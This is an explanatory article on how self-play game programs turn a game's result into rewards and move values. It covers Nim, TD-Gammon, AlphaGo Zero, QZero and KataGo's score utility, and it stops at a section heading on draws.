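# Reward specification in self-play for games without a formal measure of move quality

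## What the rules of a game define and what they leave open

In self-play, a computer program learns a game by playing against copies of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit the method with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and some video games. Training needs a number to increase, but the rules of most games provide one only at the end, when somebody has won, and do not measure how good any single move was. Whoever builds the program must therefore choose a substitute, and this choice is called reward specification.

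*Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) describes chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in terms of positions and rules for getting from one position to the next. The rules define the legal moves in each position and the one position that follows each move. They also determine whether play continues or the game has ended in a win, a loss or a draw, but they do not rank one legal move above another.

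The *result* is the outcome that the rules attach to a finished game, such as a win, a draw or a score. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to maximize. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives the common choice for board games: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move before the end. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each legal move a probability. The *value* of a position is an estimate of the result a player can expect from it. This estimate depends on the policies in use, since a beginner may lose a position that a grandmaster would win.

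The consequence of a bad move can come many moves later. Plaat recounts a 1990 game between Chinook, a checkers program by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, and Marion Tinsley, the human world champion. Chinook made a mistake on the tenth move. Tinsley remarked on it at once, and the program resigned after move 36. Schaeffer later checked his database and found that Tinsley had picked the only strategy that could have beaten Chinook from that point. The rules of checkers define what counts as a loss, but they don't provide a way to identify the tenth move as its cause.

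A program can still learn a great deal without anyone grading its moves. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that learned an online strategy game without human games to imitate or reward shaping (extra rewards during play for events the designers think helpful). Over a two-month deployment it held the top of the public ladder for two-player games and beat the strongest humans, though the paper adds the condition "given enough compute". A program can therefore become very strong while what makes a move good remains an open question, although for one class of games mathematics answers that question exactly.

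### Perfect-play value

In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether the value of a chess position, and the best move in it, could be defined objectively, without appeal to psychological notions such as a "perfect player". Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated his paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and corrected several common accounts of it. Zermelo considered two-player games with strictly opposed interests, a finite number of positions, no element of chance and, as in chess, no hidden information.

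By Zermelo's condition, White can force a win within a given number of moves exactly when there is a set of continuations, each ending in a White win within that number, that covers every move Black could make at each turn. If no such set exists for any number of moves, White may still be able to avoid defeat forever, which counts as a draw. Otherwise, Black can force a win. Every position therefore belongs to one of three classes, and its *perfect-play value* is the result when neither side makes a mistake.

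Zermelo also claimed that a forced win never takes more moves than the game has positions. He argued that a longer win would have to repeat a position, and that White could have played the second continuation the first time. Dénes König noticed that Zermelo had assumed Black would also play the same way the first time as the second. László Kalmár closed the gap in a paper of 1928–29.

Modern textbooks reach the three classes by *backward induction*, which means working back from finished games, and they often credit the technique to Zermelo. Schwalbe and Walker point out that he made no use of it. The first such proof seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book of 1944. The technique suits any game that must end after a limited number of moves. Let V(s) stand for the perfect-play value of position s from the first player's side, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a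 loss. Then:

- if the game is over at s, V(s) is the result;
- if the first player is to move, V(s) is the largest value among the positions that one legal move can reach;
- if the second player is to move, V(s) is the smallest of those values.

The calculation begins with positions from which every move ends the game. It then assigns values to positions from which every move leads to a position that already has one, and continues until the starting position has a value. Dice complicate this only a little, because V at a throw is the average over the possible outcomes.

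We can now define the quality of a move exactly, as the value V of the position it produces. The first player can't raise V by moving, since V already assumes the best choice, but can lower it by making a mistake. A table or solver that supplies V for any position is an *oracle*. With an oracle, a program could receive a correct grade for every move instead of one number at the end of the game.

### A worked example: Nim

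In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A heap of five allows five different moves, since a player can leave four, three, two, one or no counters. The number of legal moves in a position therefore equals the total number of counters, as Zhou and Riis (2022) note in *Impartial Games*, so heaps of 1, 3 and 5 counters allow nine moves.

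Working back, the first useful fact concerns two equal heaps. The player to move loses, because the opponent can copy every move in the other heap and so takes the last counter. The next concerns heaps of 1, 2 and 3, where the player to move has six options. The opponent can answer each of them by leaving two equal heaps:

- removing the 1 leaves 2 and 3, and the opponent cuts the 3 to 2;
- cutting the 2 to 1 leaves 1, 1 and 3, and the opponent removes the 3;
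- removing the 2 leaves 1 and 3, and the opponent cuts the 3 to 1;
- cutting the 3 to 2 leaves 1, 2 and 2, and the opponent removes the 1;
- cutting the 3 to 1 leaves 1, 2 and 1, and the opponent removes the 2;
- removing the 3 leaves 1 and 2, and the opponent cuts the 2 to 1.

So 1, 2, 3 is also lost for the player to move. These two facts are enough to grade all nine moves from the starting position.

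| Move | Heaps left | A winning reply for the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 3, 5 | 5 to 3, leaving 3, 3 |
| 3 to 2 | 1, 2, 5 | 5 to 3, leaving 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 to 1 | 1, 1, 5 | 5 to 0, leaving 1, 1 |
| 3 to 0 | 1, 5 | 5 to 1, leaving 1, 1 |
| 5 to 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 4 to 2, leaving 1, 3, 2 |
| 5 to 3 | 1, 3, 3 | 1 to 0, leaving 3, 3 |
| 5 to 2 | 1, 3, 2 | none |
| 5 to 1 | 1, 3, 1 | 3 to 0, leaving 1, 1 |
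| 5 to 0 | 1, 3 | 3 to 1, leaving 1, 1 |

Only the reduction of 5 to 2 keeps the win. The other eight moves each turn a won position into a lost one.

A rule that the American mathematician Charles Bouton published in 1901 gives the same answer without any search. A player writes the heap sizes in binary, one under the other, then writes 1 below each column with an odd number of ones and 0 below each of the others. The result is the *nim-sum*. For heaps of 1, 3 and 5, the rows are 001, 011 and 101. Every column has an odd number of ones, so the nim-sum is 111. A player who leaves a nim-sum of zero wins with correct play. To reach zero from 111, the player must change all three binary digits of a single heap. This would reduce the heap of 5 from 101 to 010, which is 2. The same change would increase the heap of 1 to 6 or the heap of 3 to 4, and players may not add counters.

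The proof has two steps. From a nim-sum of zero, any move changes at least one digit of one heap, which makes some column odd and the nim-sum nonzero. From any other nim-sum, the player can choose a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flip its digits in every odd column. This makes the heap smaller, so the move is legal, and it brings the nim-sum to zero. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, and the player who faces it has just lost. A player who can leave a nim-sum of zero once can therefore do so on every later turn until the counters run out.

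Nim with heaps of 1, 3 and 5 counters has 48 possible positions, and only eight are lost for the player to move, so a complete list of the lost positions would fit on a postcard. The rules decide the winner by who takes the last counter and don't mention the binary digits used in the winning method. Zhou and Riis found that self-play programs have great trouble learning this method on larger boards. A beginner who opens by removing the single counter may still win if the opponent also errs, and the result wouldn't show that the opening move was wrong.

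### Where the measure is missing

Every position in chess and Go has a value under perfect play, but nobody can compute it in general. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, contrasted chess with Nim, where a simple binary formula evaluates any position. For chess he proposed a formula that only estimates the value. Chess and Go have too many positions for an exhaustive calculation. The exact number of legal Go positions is known, and is about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰. For chess, *Sequencing Chess* (2016) gives a rough estimate of 10⁴², give or take seven powers of ten. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* uses 10⁴⁷ for chess and puts humanity's total information storage in the order of 10²⁰ bytes. At one byte per position, a full table for chess would need about 10²⁷ times that capacity.

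Smaller games have been solved to different degrees. *An Upper Bound on the Complexity of Tablut* (2021) lists nine men's morris, with at most 3 × 10¹¹ positions, as strongly solved, checkers, with at most 5 × 10²⁰, as weakly solved, and chess and Go as unsolved. A strong solution gives best play from every legal position. A weak solution gives each side a strategy that secures the result of perfect play from the start of the game, and it can omit positions that this strategy never reaches. Schaeffer and his team proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw, but that proof is not enough to grade an arbitrary checkers move. Partial oracles help near the end of a game. The checkers program Chinook, for example, had a database with perfect knowledge of every position with eight or fewer pieces.

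In other games the difficulty lies in defining move quality, and more computing power would not remove it. Perfect-play value works because it is a guarantee that a player in a winning position can win however the opponent plays. With three players, this guarantee can fail. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cora take turns in that order at Nim, with the last counter winning as before, and Ann faces heaps of 1 and 3. Three of her four moves let Ben or Cora win with correct play. Her remaining move cuts the 3 to 2, leaving Ben with 1 and 2, from which he cannot win. If he cuts the 2 to 1, Cora must take one of the two remaining counters and Ann takes the last. If he does anything else, Cora wins. All of Ben's moves lose, so the rules give him no reason to choose one over another, and the value of Ann's move depends entirely on his choice.

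The general concept for such cases is the *best response*, which Zhang and colleagues define as the policy that maximises a player's payoff given the policies of all the other players. The best response may therefore change when the other players' policies change. This is true even when the other player is a partner who wants the same result. In bridge, where two pairs compete, players use bids to tell their partners about their cards, and a bid that is excellent under one pair's conventions may be disastrous under another's. Two strangers who each know a sound system can therefore play badly together without either making a mistake by the standards of his own system.

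Two-player games with hidden information or simultaneous moves lie between these cases and chess. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each throw with probability one third breaks even on average against anyone, so the game has a value of zero. Which throw is best depends on how the opponent chooses. For example, paper always wins against someone who always throws rock. The quality of a single move in such games is therefore much less definite than the value guaranteed by a policy, which sets the probability of each move.

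Finally, the rules of some contests do not determine a winner. The rules of a formal debate may fix the order of speakers and their speaking times, but somebody must still decide who argued better. In three-player Nim, everyone at least agrees on who took the last counter. A debate ends with no such fact, so even the final reward has to come from a *judge*, a person or model whose verdict decides the result.

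### Ties among winning moves

Knowing the value of every move under perfect play would still not fully rank the moves. Plaat puts the number of legal moves at around 35 in a typical chess position and around 250 in Go. When the result can only be a win, a draw or a loss, perfect-play values sort these moves into at most three grades, so many moves must tie. A chess move that forces mate in three and one that wins after sixty moves both score 1. In a lost position every move scores −1, including the one that makes the win hardest for the opponent.

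Zermelo dealt with this by counting as "correct" only the play that wins in the fewest moves or, in a lost position, delays the loss longest. This convention is reasonable, but it adds to the rules of chess, which treat a slow win and a fast win as the same result.

Speed does not break every tie either. In Nim with heaps of 1, 3 and 3, the player to move can win by removing the single counter, which leaves 3 and 3, or by cutting either heap of 3 to 2, which leaves 1, 2 and 3. Either way, the loser can make the game last at most six more moves. But the first move is easier to follow up, because the winner need only copy the opponent, whereas the second requires the winner to know the binary rule or remember the right answer to each of six replies. The choice does not matter to a perfect player, but a beginner is safer taking the single counter.

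The rules also leave open how difficult a move is for the opponent to answer. When Chinook defended its checkers title in 1995, the 32-game match ended with one win and 31 draws. Checkers is a draw with perfect play, so a move that preserves the draw scores 0 whether it leaves the opponent a dozen adequate replies or a single obscure one. A player who hopes to win has good reason to prefer the move with the single obscure reply. Ranking drawing moves this way requires knowing which replies a particular opponent is likely to miss, and neither the rules nor the perfect-play value contains that information.

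## How the result of a game becomes a value for each move

A game lasts about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go, counting both sides (Silver, Huang and colleagues, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). A program that learns from the final result has to work out how much each move contributed to it. Researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*.

The crudest method assigns the game's final result to every move as its value, so the winner's blunders count as good moves and the loser's best moves count as bad ones. Without an oracle to supply the perfect-play value after each move, the program has to estimate that value from the results of its own games.

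### Temporal-difference learning in TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon, a game in which two players roll dice and race their pieces around a board, by playing both sides. The network estimates the result of the game from any position. After each roll, the program gives each legal move the network's estimate for the position it leads to, then plays the move with the best estimate for the player whose turn it is.

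The network learns by comparing successive predictions. If White's estimated chance of winning rises from 0.4 in one position to 0.7 in the next, the earlier estimate was probably too low, and the program can correct it before the game is over. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, gives the simplest version. The network's output P_t is White's probability of winning from position t, and the final reward z is 1 if White wins and 0 if Black wins. After each move, the program changes the network's weights w, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, by

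Δw_t = α (P_{t+1} − P_t) Σ_{k=1…t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w P_k

The learning rate α is a small constant that sets the size of each correction. The gradient ∇_w P_k is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k. The sum applies the latest change in prediction to the current position and all earlier ones, and the factor λ^{t−k} shrinks the correction for positions further back. The actual result, z, enters the calculation after the last position, where it takes the place of P_{t+1}.

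The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, each change in prediction corrects only the position just before it, so the program trains each estimate to match the next one. At λ = 1, the correction applies at full strength to every earlier position, which in effect trains every estimate on the final result. Tesauro used λ = 0.7 and α = 0.1 in the 1992 experiments.

Consider a game with three positions, which the network rates 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 for White, and which White wins. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each position has its own weight, so that correcting one estimate leaves the others alone. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7:

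- The fall from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the first estimate by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
- The rise from 0.4 to 0.7 raises the second estimate by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and the first by 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021.
- The rise from 0.7 to the result of 1 raises the third estimate by 0.03, the second by 0.021 and the first by 0.7 × 0.021 = 0.0147.

| Position | Before the game | After, λ = 0 | After, λ = 0.7 | After, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
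| First | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.526 | 0.550 |
| Second | 0.400 | 0.430 | 0.451 | 0.460 |
| Third | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.730 |

With λ = 1, every estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 1, including the estimate for the first position. With λ = 0, the first estimate falls even though White won, because the next position had a lower estimate. The win can affect the first estimate only through the second. If White won the identical game repeatedly, the first estimate would also fall in the second and third games, then begin to rise in the fourth.

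With a high λ, a position's value is based on the true result, but the position also gets credit or blame for everything that happened afterwards. A low λ isolates the effect of a single move if the next estimate is sound. Tesauro wrote in 1992 that the network improves only when the next prediction is closer to the true expected result than the current one. Predictions don't necessarily become steadily more accurate towards the end of a game, although positions there have the advantage of being close to a certain result. In Tesauro's experiments with simple endgames, the network's errors grew as the game drew to a close.

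TD-Gammon started with random weights, so it played randomly at first, and its early games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the raw board position played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program trained on expert games. Later versions added handcrafted descriptions of the position and a short search. Version 2.1 played 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, and lost by one point overall. Forty games is a small sample when dice affect the results, but Robertie also judged from the program's play that it was very close to the best humans.

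Tesauro thought the dice partly explained this success. They produce varied positions on their own and help ensure that even random play eventually ends. They also make the true value of a position change smoothly, since a small change on the board usually makes a small change in the chance of winning. In a game without chance, a program playing itself could settle into a narrow set of positions and a poor strategy that works only against itself. Tesauro cited earlier work that had found such failures in checkers and Go.

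### Inaccurate values that still rank moves correctly

TD-Gammon played at master level even though its estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, where a point is the stake for an ordinary win. Choosing between moves at that level often depends on much smaller differences.

Tesauro explained this by distinguishing absolute accuracy from relative accuracy. The positions a player chooses between are all one move from the current position, so they are similar, and the network tends to misjudge them by similar amounts. Suppose two moves are really worth 0.20 and 0.15 points and the network overrates both by 0.12. It then scores them 0.32 and 0.27, which are both far too high but still rank the better move first.

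A network with more accurate estimates can still choose the worse move. In an illustration from the 1992 paper, the true chances of winning after each of two possible moves are 0.846 and 0.840. One network estimates 0.842 and 0.843, both within half a percentage point, but ranks the wrong move first. Another estimates 0.719 and 0.621, which is far off, but ranks the right move first.

Those figures were hypothetical, but Tesauro also took measurements from an endgame in which both sides only have to remove their pieces from the board. Conventional methods solve this endgame almost exactly, so Tesauro could check the network against them. The network chose moves well even though its estimates were typically off by about 10 percent and accurate play required distinctions of 1 percent or less. During training, the prediction error kept falling while move quality usually peaked after some tens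 of thousands of games and then declined, so a falling error is not proof that a program is choosing better moves. Tesauro suggested this might be because the test positions came from a different set of games, or because training minimized prediction error when the choice of move was what mattered.

Whether the errors cancel also depends on how similar the alternative moves are. In chess, one legal move may exchange queens while another pushes a pawn, and a network could easily overrate one of the resulting positions and underrate the other. Tesauro expected chess and Go to be harder for this method, partly because a piece's value in those games depends more on where the other pieces are.

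### Policy gradients

A program can also learn which moves to play without first estimating the value of positions. Silver and colleagues did this in one stage of training AlphaGo, the Go program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2016. They began with a policy network that imitated human experts. This network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, a precaution against learning to beat only its current self. After each game, they adjusted its weights ρ at every move a_t by a step proportional to

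z_t ∇_ρ log p_ρ(a_t | s_t)

Here p_ρ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the network gave to the move it played in position s_t, and z_t is +1 if the player who made the move won the game and −1 if that player lost. The gradient is the direction that makes the move more likely. The update therefore raises the probability of every move the winner made and lowers the probability of every move the loser made. The formula has no term for how good an individual move was, so a blunder in a won game gets the same value of +1 as the move that won it.

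The method relies on averages over many games. Suppose two players are equally strong and a certain mistake reduces the chance of winning from 50 to 40 percent. Over 100 games with that mistake, the updates will encourage it about 40 times and discourage it about 60 times, for a net of −20. Luck alone typically shifts the total by about 10 in either direction, so the mistake is just detectable. A mistake that reduces the chance of winning by only one percentage point would take about 10,000 games to stand out as clearly. In Go, almost no position recurs that often after the opening, so the network has to combine results from similar positions.

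The network trained on game results won more than 80 percent of its games against the imitation network it started from. It also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, even though Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations per move and the network did not look ahead.

A single result per game caused a different problem when Silver and colleagues trained a separate *value network* to predict the winner from a position. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so 150 positions from one game hold much less information about position values than 150 from separate games. The network therefore memorized who had won particular games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new games. The researchers then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on only one position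 from each. This brought the errors to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

The most direct way to isolate the effect of one move is a *rollout*, which plays the resulting position to the end many times and averages the results. Backgammon analysts in the 1990s graded difficult moves this way, but Tesauro reported that a single decision usually took several hours of computing. A program that plays millions of training games needs a method that takes far less computing.

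AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that used no human games, replaced the rollout with a tree search guided by a neural network. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one network to output, for each position, a probability p for every move and a value v for the player to move. For each move a from a position s, the search stores the network's probability P(s, a), the number of visits so far N(s, a), and the average network value Q(s, a) of the positions it has reached through that move.

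One pass of the search, called a simulation, works as follows:

1. Starting from the current position, choose the move with the largest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), and repeat this from each new position until reaching one that the search has not yet evaluated.
2. Run the network on that position to get its move probabilities and its value v.
3. Go back along the path, add one to each visit count and include v in each average, reversing its sign for the opponent's moves.

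The term U is a bonus for moves that the network rates as likely but the search has seldom tried:

U(s, a) = c P(s, a) √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The constant c controls how much the search explores. The bonus shrinks each time the search visits a move, so the search keeps returning to a move only if its average value stays high. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

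For example, the network might give probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three legal moves in a position, A, B and C. After 100 simulations, A might have 80 visits, B 15 and C 5. Counts like these would arise if c were 1 and the positions reached through the three moves had average values of 0.40, 0.27 and 0.13, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The bonuses would then be about 0.06, 0.19 and 0.33, so each move's total would be close to 0.46. The move with the highest total receives the next visit, which lowers its bonus.

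The visit counts N become new probabilities π, with each move's probability proportional to N^{1/τ}. The temperature τ controls how strongly the most visited move dominates. At τ = 1, each move's probability equals its share of the visits, here 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. AlphaGo Zero chose moves at random with these probabilities for the first 30 moves of each training game, then played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the current position so that every move had some chance of being tried. This noise helps vary the games, since Go has no dice.

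When the game ends, each stored position has two targets. The visit shares π are the target for the network's move probabilities, and the result z, which is +1 or −1 for the player to move, is the target for its value. Training reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c′ ‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the network's weights. The squared term measures the error in the predicted result. The sum measures how far the move probabilities are from the visit shares and is smallest when they match. The last term discourages large weights, with a small constant c′, to keep the network from memorizing its training data.

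In the example, using natural logarithms, the sum adds 0.82 to the loss before training and would add 0.61 if the network's probabilities became 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If the network had valued the position at 0.3, the squared term would be 0.49 after a win and 1.69 after a loss. The result therefore affects how the network values the position, but the target for its move probabilities is the same after a win or a loss.

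The method differs most from policy gradients here. The network gives each move a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training on the visit shares changes each score in proportion to the target minus the current probability, which is +0.30 for A, −0.15 for B and −0.15 for C. If the player chose A and lost because of a blunder forty moves later, a policy gradient would change the scores in proportion to −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2, making the best move less likely, while the AlphaGo Zero update would still make it more likely.

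The retrained network then guides the search in the next round of games, and those searches produce new targets. In the first run, AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero to chess, shogi and Go, under the name AlphaZero. Since chess games can be drawn, the game result z could also be 0, and the network's output v estimated the expected result instead of the probability of winning. The loss function stayed the same for all three games. AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network for self-play only if it won more than 55 percent of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated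 a single network continually. Generating the training games took 5,000 of Google's specialized processors.

### Why search can grade a move, and when it gets the grade wrong

Tree search uses the rules to work out where each move leads, so it can compare alternatives from the same position without depending on what the players did later in the game. It resembles the backward induction described earlier, except that it examines a tiny part of the tree and uses the network's estimate wherever it stops before the end of the game.

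*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a move that wins a pawn. The network may initially give the move a high probability, but the search finds a dangerous reply, which lowers the move's average value, so the search visits a safer move more often. Training on the visit shares then raises the probability the network gives the safer move in similar positions.

This helps only if the search chooses better moves than the network does on its own, and match results show that it does. Programmers usually report strength as an Elo rating, fitted so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their scores against each other. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75 percent of games. In a longer training run, AlphaGo Zero's network reached 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move, and the full program with search reached 5,185.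 Braun trained a chess program for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). The finished network was rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move and 3,251 with 100,000. The chess ratings come from matches against a chess program at fixed settings, so they are not comparable with the Go ratings.

Silver and colleagues write that the search probabilities usually select much stronger moves. Dwarkesh Patel overstates this in the introduction to his podcast interview with Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo. He writes that tree search "suggests a strictly better action every single move" and so sidesteps credit assignment. His contrast with policy gradients is sound, but "strictly better" is too strong. Ratings average over many games, so they don't rule out positions in which the search replaces a good move with a bad one.

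Such a replacement can happen whenever the value estimate is wrong. In the three-move example, suppose the network overrates the positions after C by 0.4, so that their average value appears to be 0.53 instead of 0.13. With the other numbers unchanged, 100 simulations would give about 30 visits to A, 9 to B and 61 to C. The training target would then favour the worst of the three moves. More simulations would make this worse if the network overrated every position they reached after C by the same amount. They would help only if the search reached positions that the network judged correctly, or the end of the game.

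Tesauro's cancellation of errors is less reliable when a program searches several moves ahead than when it looks only one move ahead. The deeper positions may have little in common, so there is less reason to expect the network to misjudge them all by the same amount. Averaging reduces the independent errors but can't remove a consistent bias towards one type of position.

The results of the games can correct this error. If C is bad and the program keeps losing after playing it, training on z will lower the value of those positions, and later searches will give C fewer visits. But the opponent in self-play is a copy of the same program. If it also fails to exploit C, the program may win half of these games and the error can survive. Credit assignment therefore becomes value estimation, which still relies on the results of games between imperfect players.

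At the start of training, the network's weights are random, so its values contain almost no information, and search can get reliable information only from the finished games it reaches. Positions close to the end get useful values first, and searches from earlier positions can then use them, much as in TD-Gammon. Braun points out that very short searches mostly repeat the network's own preferences, which gives it little to learn, while very long ones produce too few games. His program increased its search budget from 300 to 800 visits per move as training progressed.

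### Learning Go without search

Search during training requires a model of the game, so that the program can look at positions without actually playing them. It also consumes most of the computing power. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go program called QZero without any search. Its network takes a position s and gives a number Q(s, a) for each of 362 moves, 361 of them points on the board and the last a pass. This number is an estimate of the reward that the move will eventually bring. The program then chooses moves with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is a temperature. (It has nothing to do with the learning rate in TD-Gammon.)

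QZero returns to the idea of comparing one prediction with the next. After a move that leads to position s′, the training target for Q(s, a) is

r − Σ_{a′} π(a′ | s′) [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

The reward r is zero until the game ends. The sum runs over the opponent's possible replies a′ and weights each one by the probability π that the program would play it. The sum has a minus sign because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved. The logarithm term adds a bonus for keeping several replies in play, which encourages exploration. With α at 0.081, the program is about 3.4 times as likely to play one move as another if its Q is 0.1 higher. That is a small difference, since even the narrowest win is worth more than 5. The final reward increases slightly with the winning margin, because Liu and Wang wanted the program to keep contesting points after the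 game was decided.

A target built from the network's own predictions can fail at the start of training. In three attempts, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values, and training could not recover. The loss stayed low because the predictions agreed with each other, but they were unrelated to who won. Liu and Wang then added an "ignition" stage, in which they trained the network on the final result of each game before switching to the formula above. All three attempts with this stage succeeded, though three runs of each kind is a small sample. This fits Tesauro's 1992 suggestion to begin with a large λ, which relies on game results, and reduce it as the predictions improve.

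QZero trained for five months on seven consumer graphics cards, one generating games and six updating the network. It could reuse stored games many times and kept up to 300 million moves in memory until Liu and Wang halved the limit. On an online platform, it settled at 5 dan, a strong amateur level, by playing the move with the highest Q without search. Liu and Wang estimate that this rank corresponds to an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100.

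QZero's estimated rating is comparable to AlphaGo's, as Liu and Wang describe it, only when AlphaGo's network plays without search, at about 2,200. The AlphaGo Zero network reached 3,055 without search, and Liu and Wang put top human professionals at roughly 3,600 to 3,800. QZero's estimate also depends on converting an online rank into a rating, so small differences mean little.

The experiment shows that a program can solve enough of the credit assignment problem in Go to reach strong amateur level without searching during training. It doesn't settle whether search is the better use of computing power. QZero had far less hardware than AlphaZero, its settings changed often during the first two months of training, and it was still improving when Liu and Wang tested it. A fair comparison would give both methods the same hardware and time, and Liu and Wang leave that to others with more resources.

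## Choosing which result to reward

Suppose a Go program must choose between two moves. One gives it a 99 percent chance of winning by half a point, and the other a 98 percent chance of winning by twenty points. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected rewards are 0.98 and 0.96, so the program plays the first move. If the reward were the margin in points, it would play the second. Under the rules of Go, the player with more points wins, however small the difference, so the win-or-loss reward follows the rules closely. Many Go players would still call the second move better.

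Rewarding only the margin can lead a program to give up certain wins. A move that wins by 60 points four times in ten and otherwise loses by 5 has an average margin of +21. A program that maximizes the average margin would choose it over a certain win by 20, and would lose six out of ten such games.

### Slack moves

In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told reporters that the program maximizes its probability of winning and so takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk", according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017). Andy Okun reported from the venue that professional players there also noticed that AlphaGo tended to play slowly when ahead.

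Go players call a move *slack* if it gives up points that the player could have kept. Hassabis's explanation covers slack moves that make a win more likely, as in the choice between 99 and 98 percent. But a win-only reward also allows a program to give up points without improving its chance of winning. If it leads by ten points near the end of the game, a move that loses two points and a move that loses none may both lead to a certain win. Both then have an expected reward of +1, so small errors in the network's estimates can determine which one the program plays.

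Slack moves leave a position winning under perfect play, so by that standard they are not mistakes. But a program can only estimate whether it is winning, and even a small misjudgment of the rest of the game can turn a half-point lead into a loss. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues write in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2020) that slack moves occasionally erode an advantage until the result changes.

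The same reward can also produce poor moves in a losing position. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* discusses the fourth game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, in which the program's play became much worse once its chance of winning fell. It made threats that Lee could easily refute, which lost points or removed later opportunities. A win-only reward is the same for a loss by thirty points as for a loss by one, so it does not penalize wasting points on a failed threat.

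### KataGo's score utility

KataGo, an open-source Go program, uses a reward that combines winning with the margin. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it by much the same loop as AlphaZero but changed the quantity that its tree search maximizes, which he calls utility. Let x be the final margin in points, positive for a win and negative for a loss. The utility is the sum of two terms:

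u_win(x) = +1 if x > 0, and −1 if x < 0

u_score(x) = c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here b is the width of the board, which is 19 at full size, and c sets how much the score counts. Wu started training with c at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. Before each search, the program sets x₀ to its network's current estimate of the margin.

The arctangent curve is steepest at x₀ and flattens on both sides. With c at 0.4, a point gained near the expected margin adds about 0.013 to the utility, the same as raising the chance of winning by two-thirds of a percentage point. A point gained 38 points away from the expected margin adds a fifth as much. Wu chose this shape to encourage simple and likely gains without making the program chase large, improbable ones. Without re-centring, a program that is 60 points ahead would be on a flat part of the curve and would lose little utility by giving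 up points.

If the expected margin in the opening choice is ten points and any loss is by half a point, the near-certain narrow win now has a utility of about 0.86 and the likely twenty-point win about 1.08, so KataGo would choose the larger win. KataGo spreads each prediction over a range of margins, which would reduce the difference between these utilities somewhat. On these figures, it would choose the larger win whenever the chance of that win was above about 88 percent. The score therefore does more than break ties between moves with equal chances of winning. The score term is always between −0.4 and +0.4, so any certain win still has a higher utility than any certain loss.

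Wu's stated purpose was to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones. A program that gives a large handicap may estimate that every move has almost no chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. A reward based only on winning then barely distinguishes the moves, but the score still separates them. *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post from Jane Street, where Wu worked, credits the score term for KataGo's strong handicap play. Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *KataGo new run* (2020), called the program "partly but not completely score maximizing" and warned that its choice between safe and aggressive moves could still depend on whether it was ahead.

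A program can also learn from the score without being rewarded for it. KataGo's network predicts the winner, the final margin and who will own each point on the board. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the error in its ownership prediction is in that corner, whereas the result alone doesn't identify where the mistake was. In two-day training runs, removing the margin and ownership predictions lowered the rating from 1,329 to 1,139, and the full program reached that lower rating about 1.65 times as efficiently. Wu didn't test KataGo without the score utility, so these runs don't show whether rewarding the margin made it stronger in even games.

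### The value of a draw

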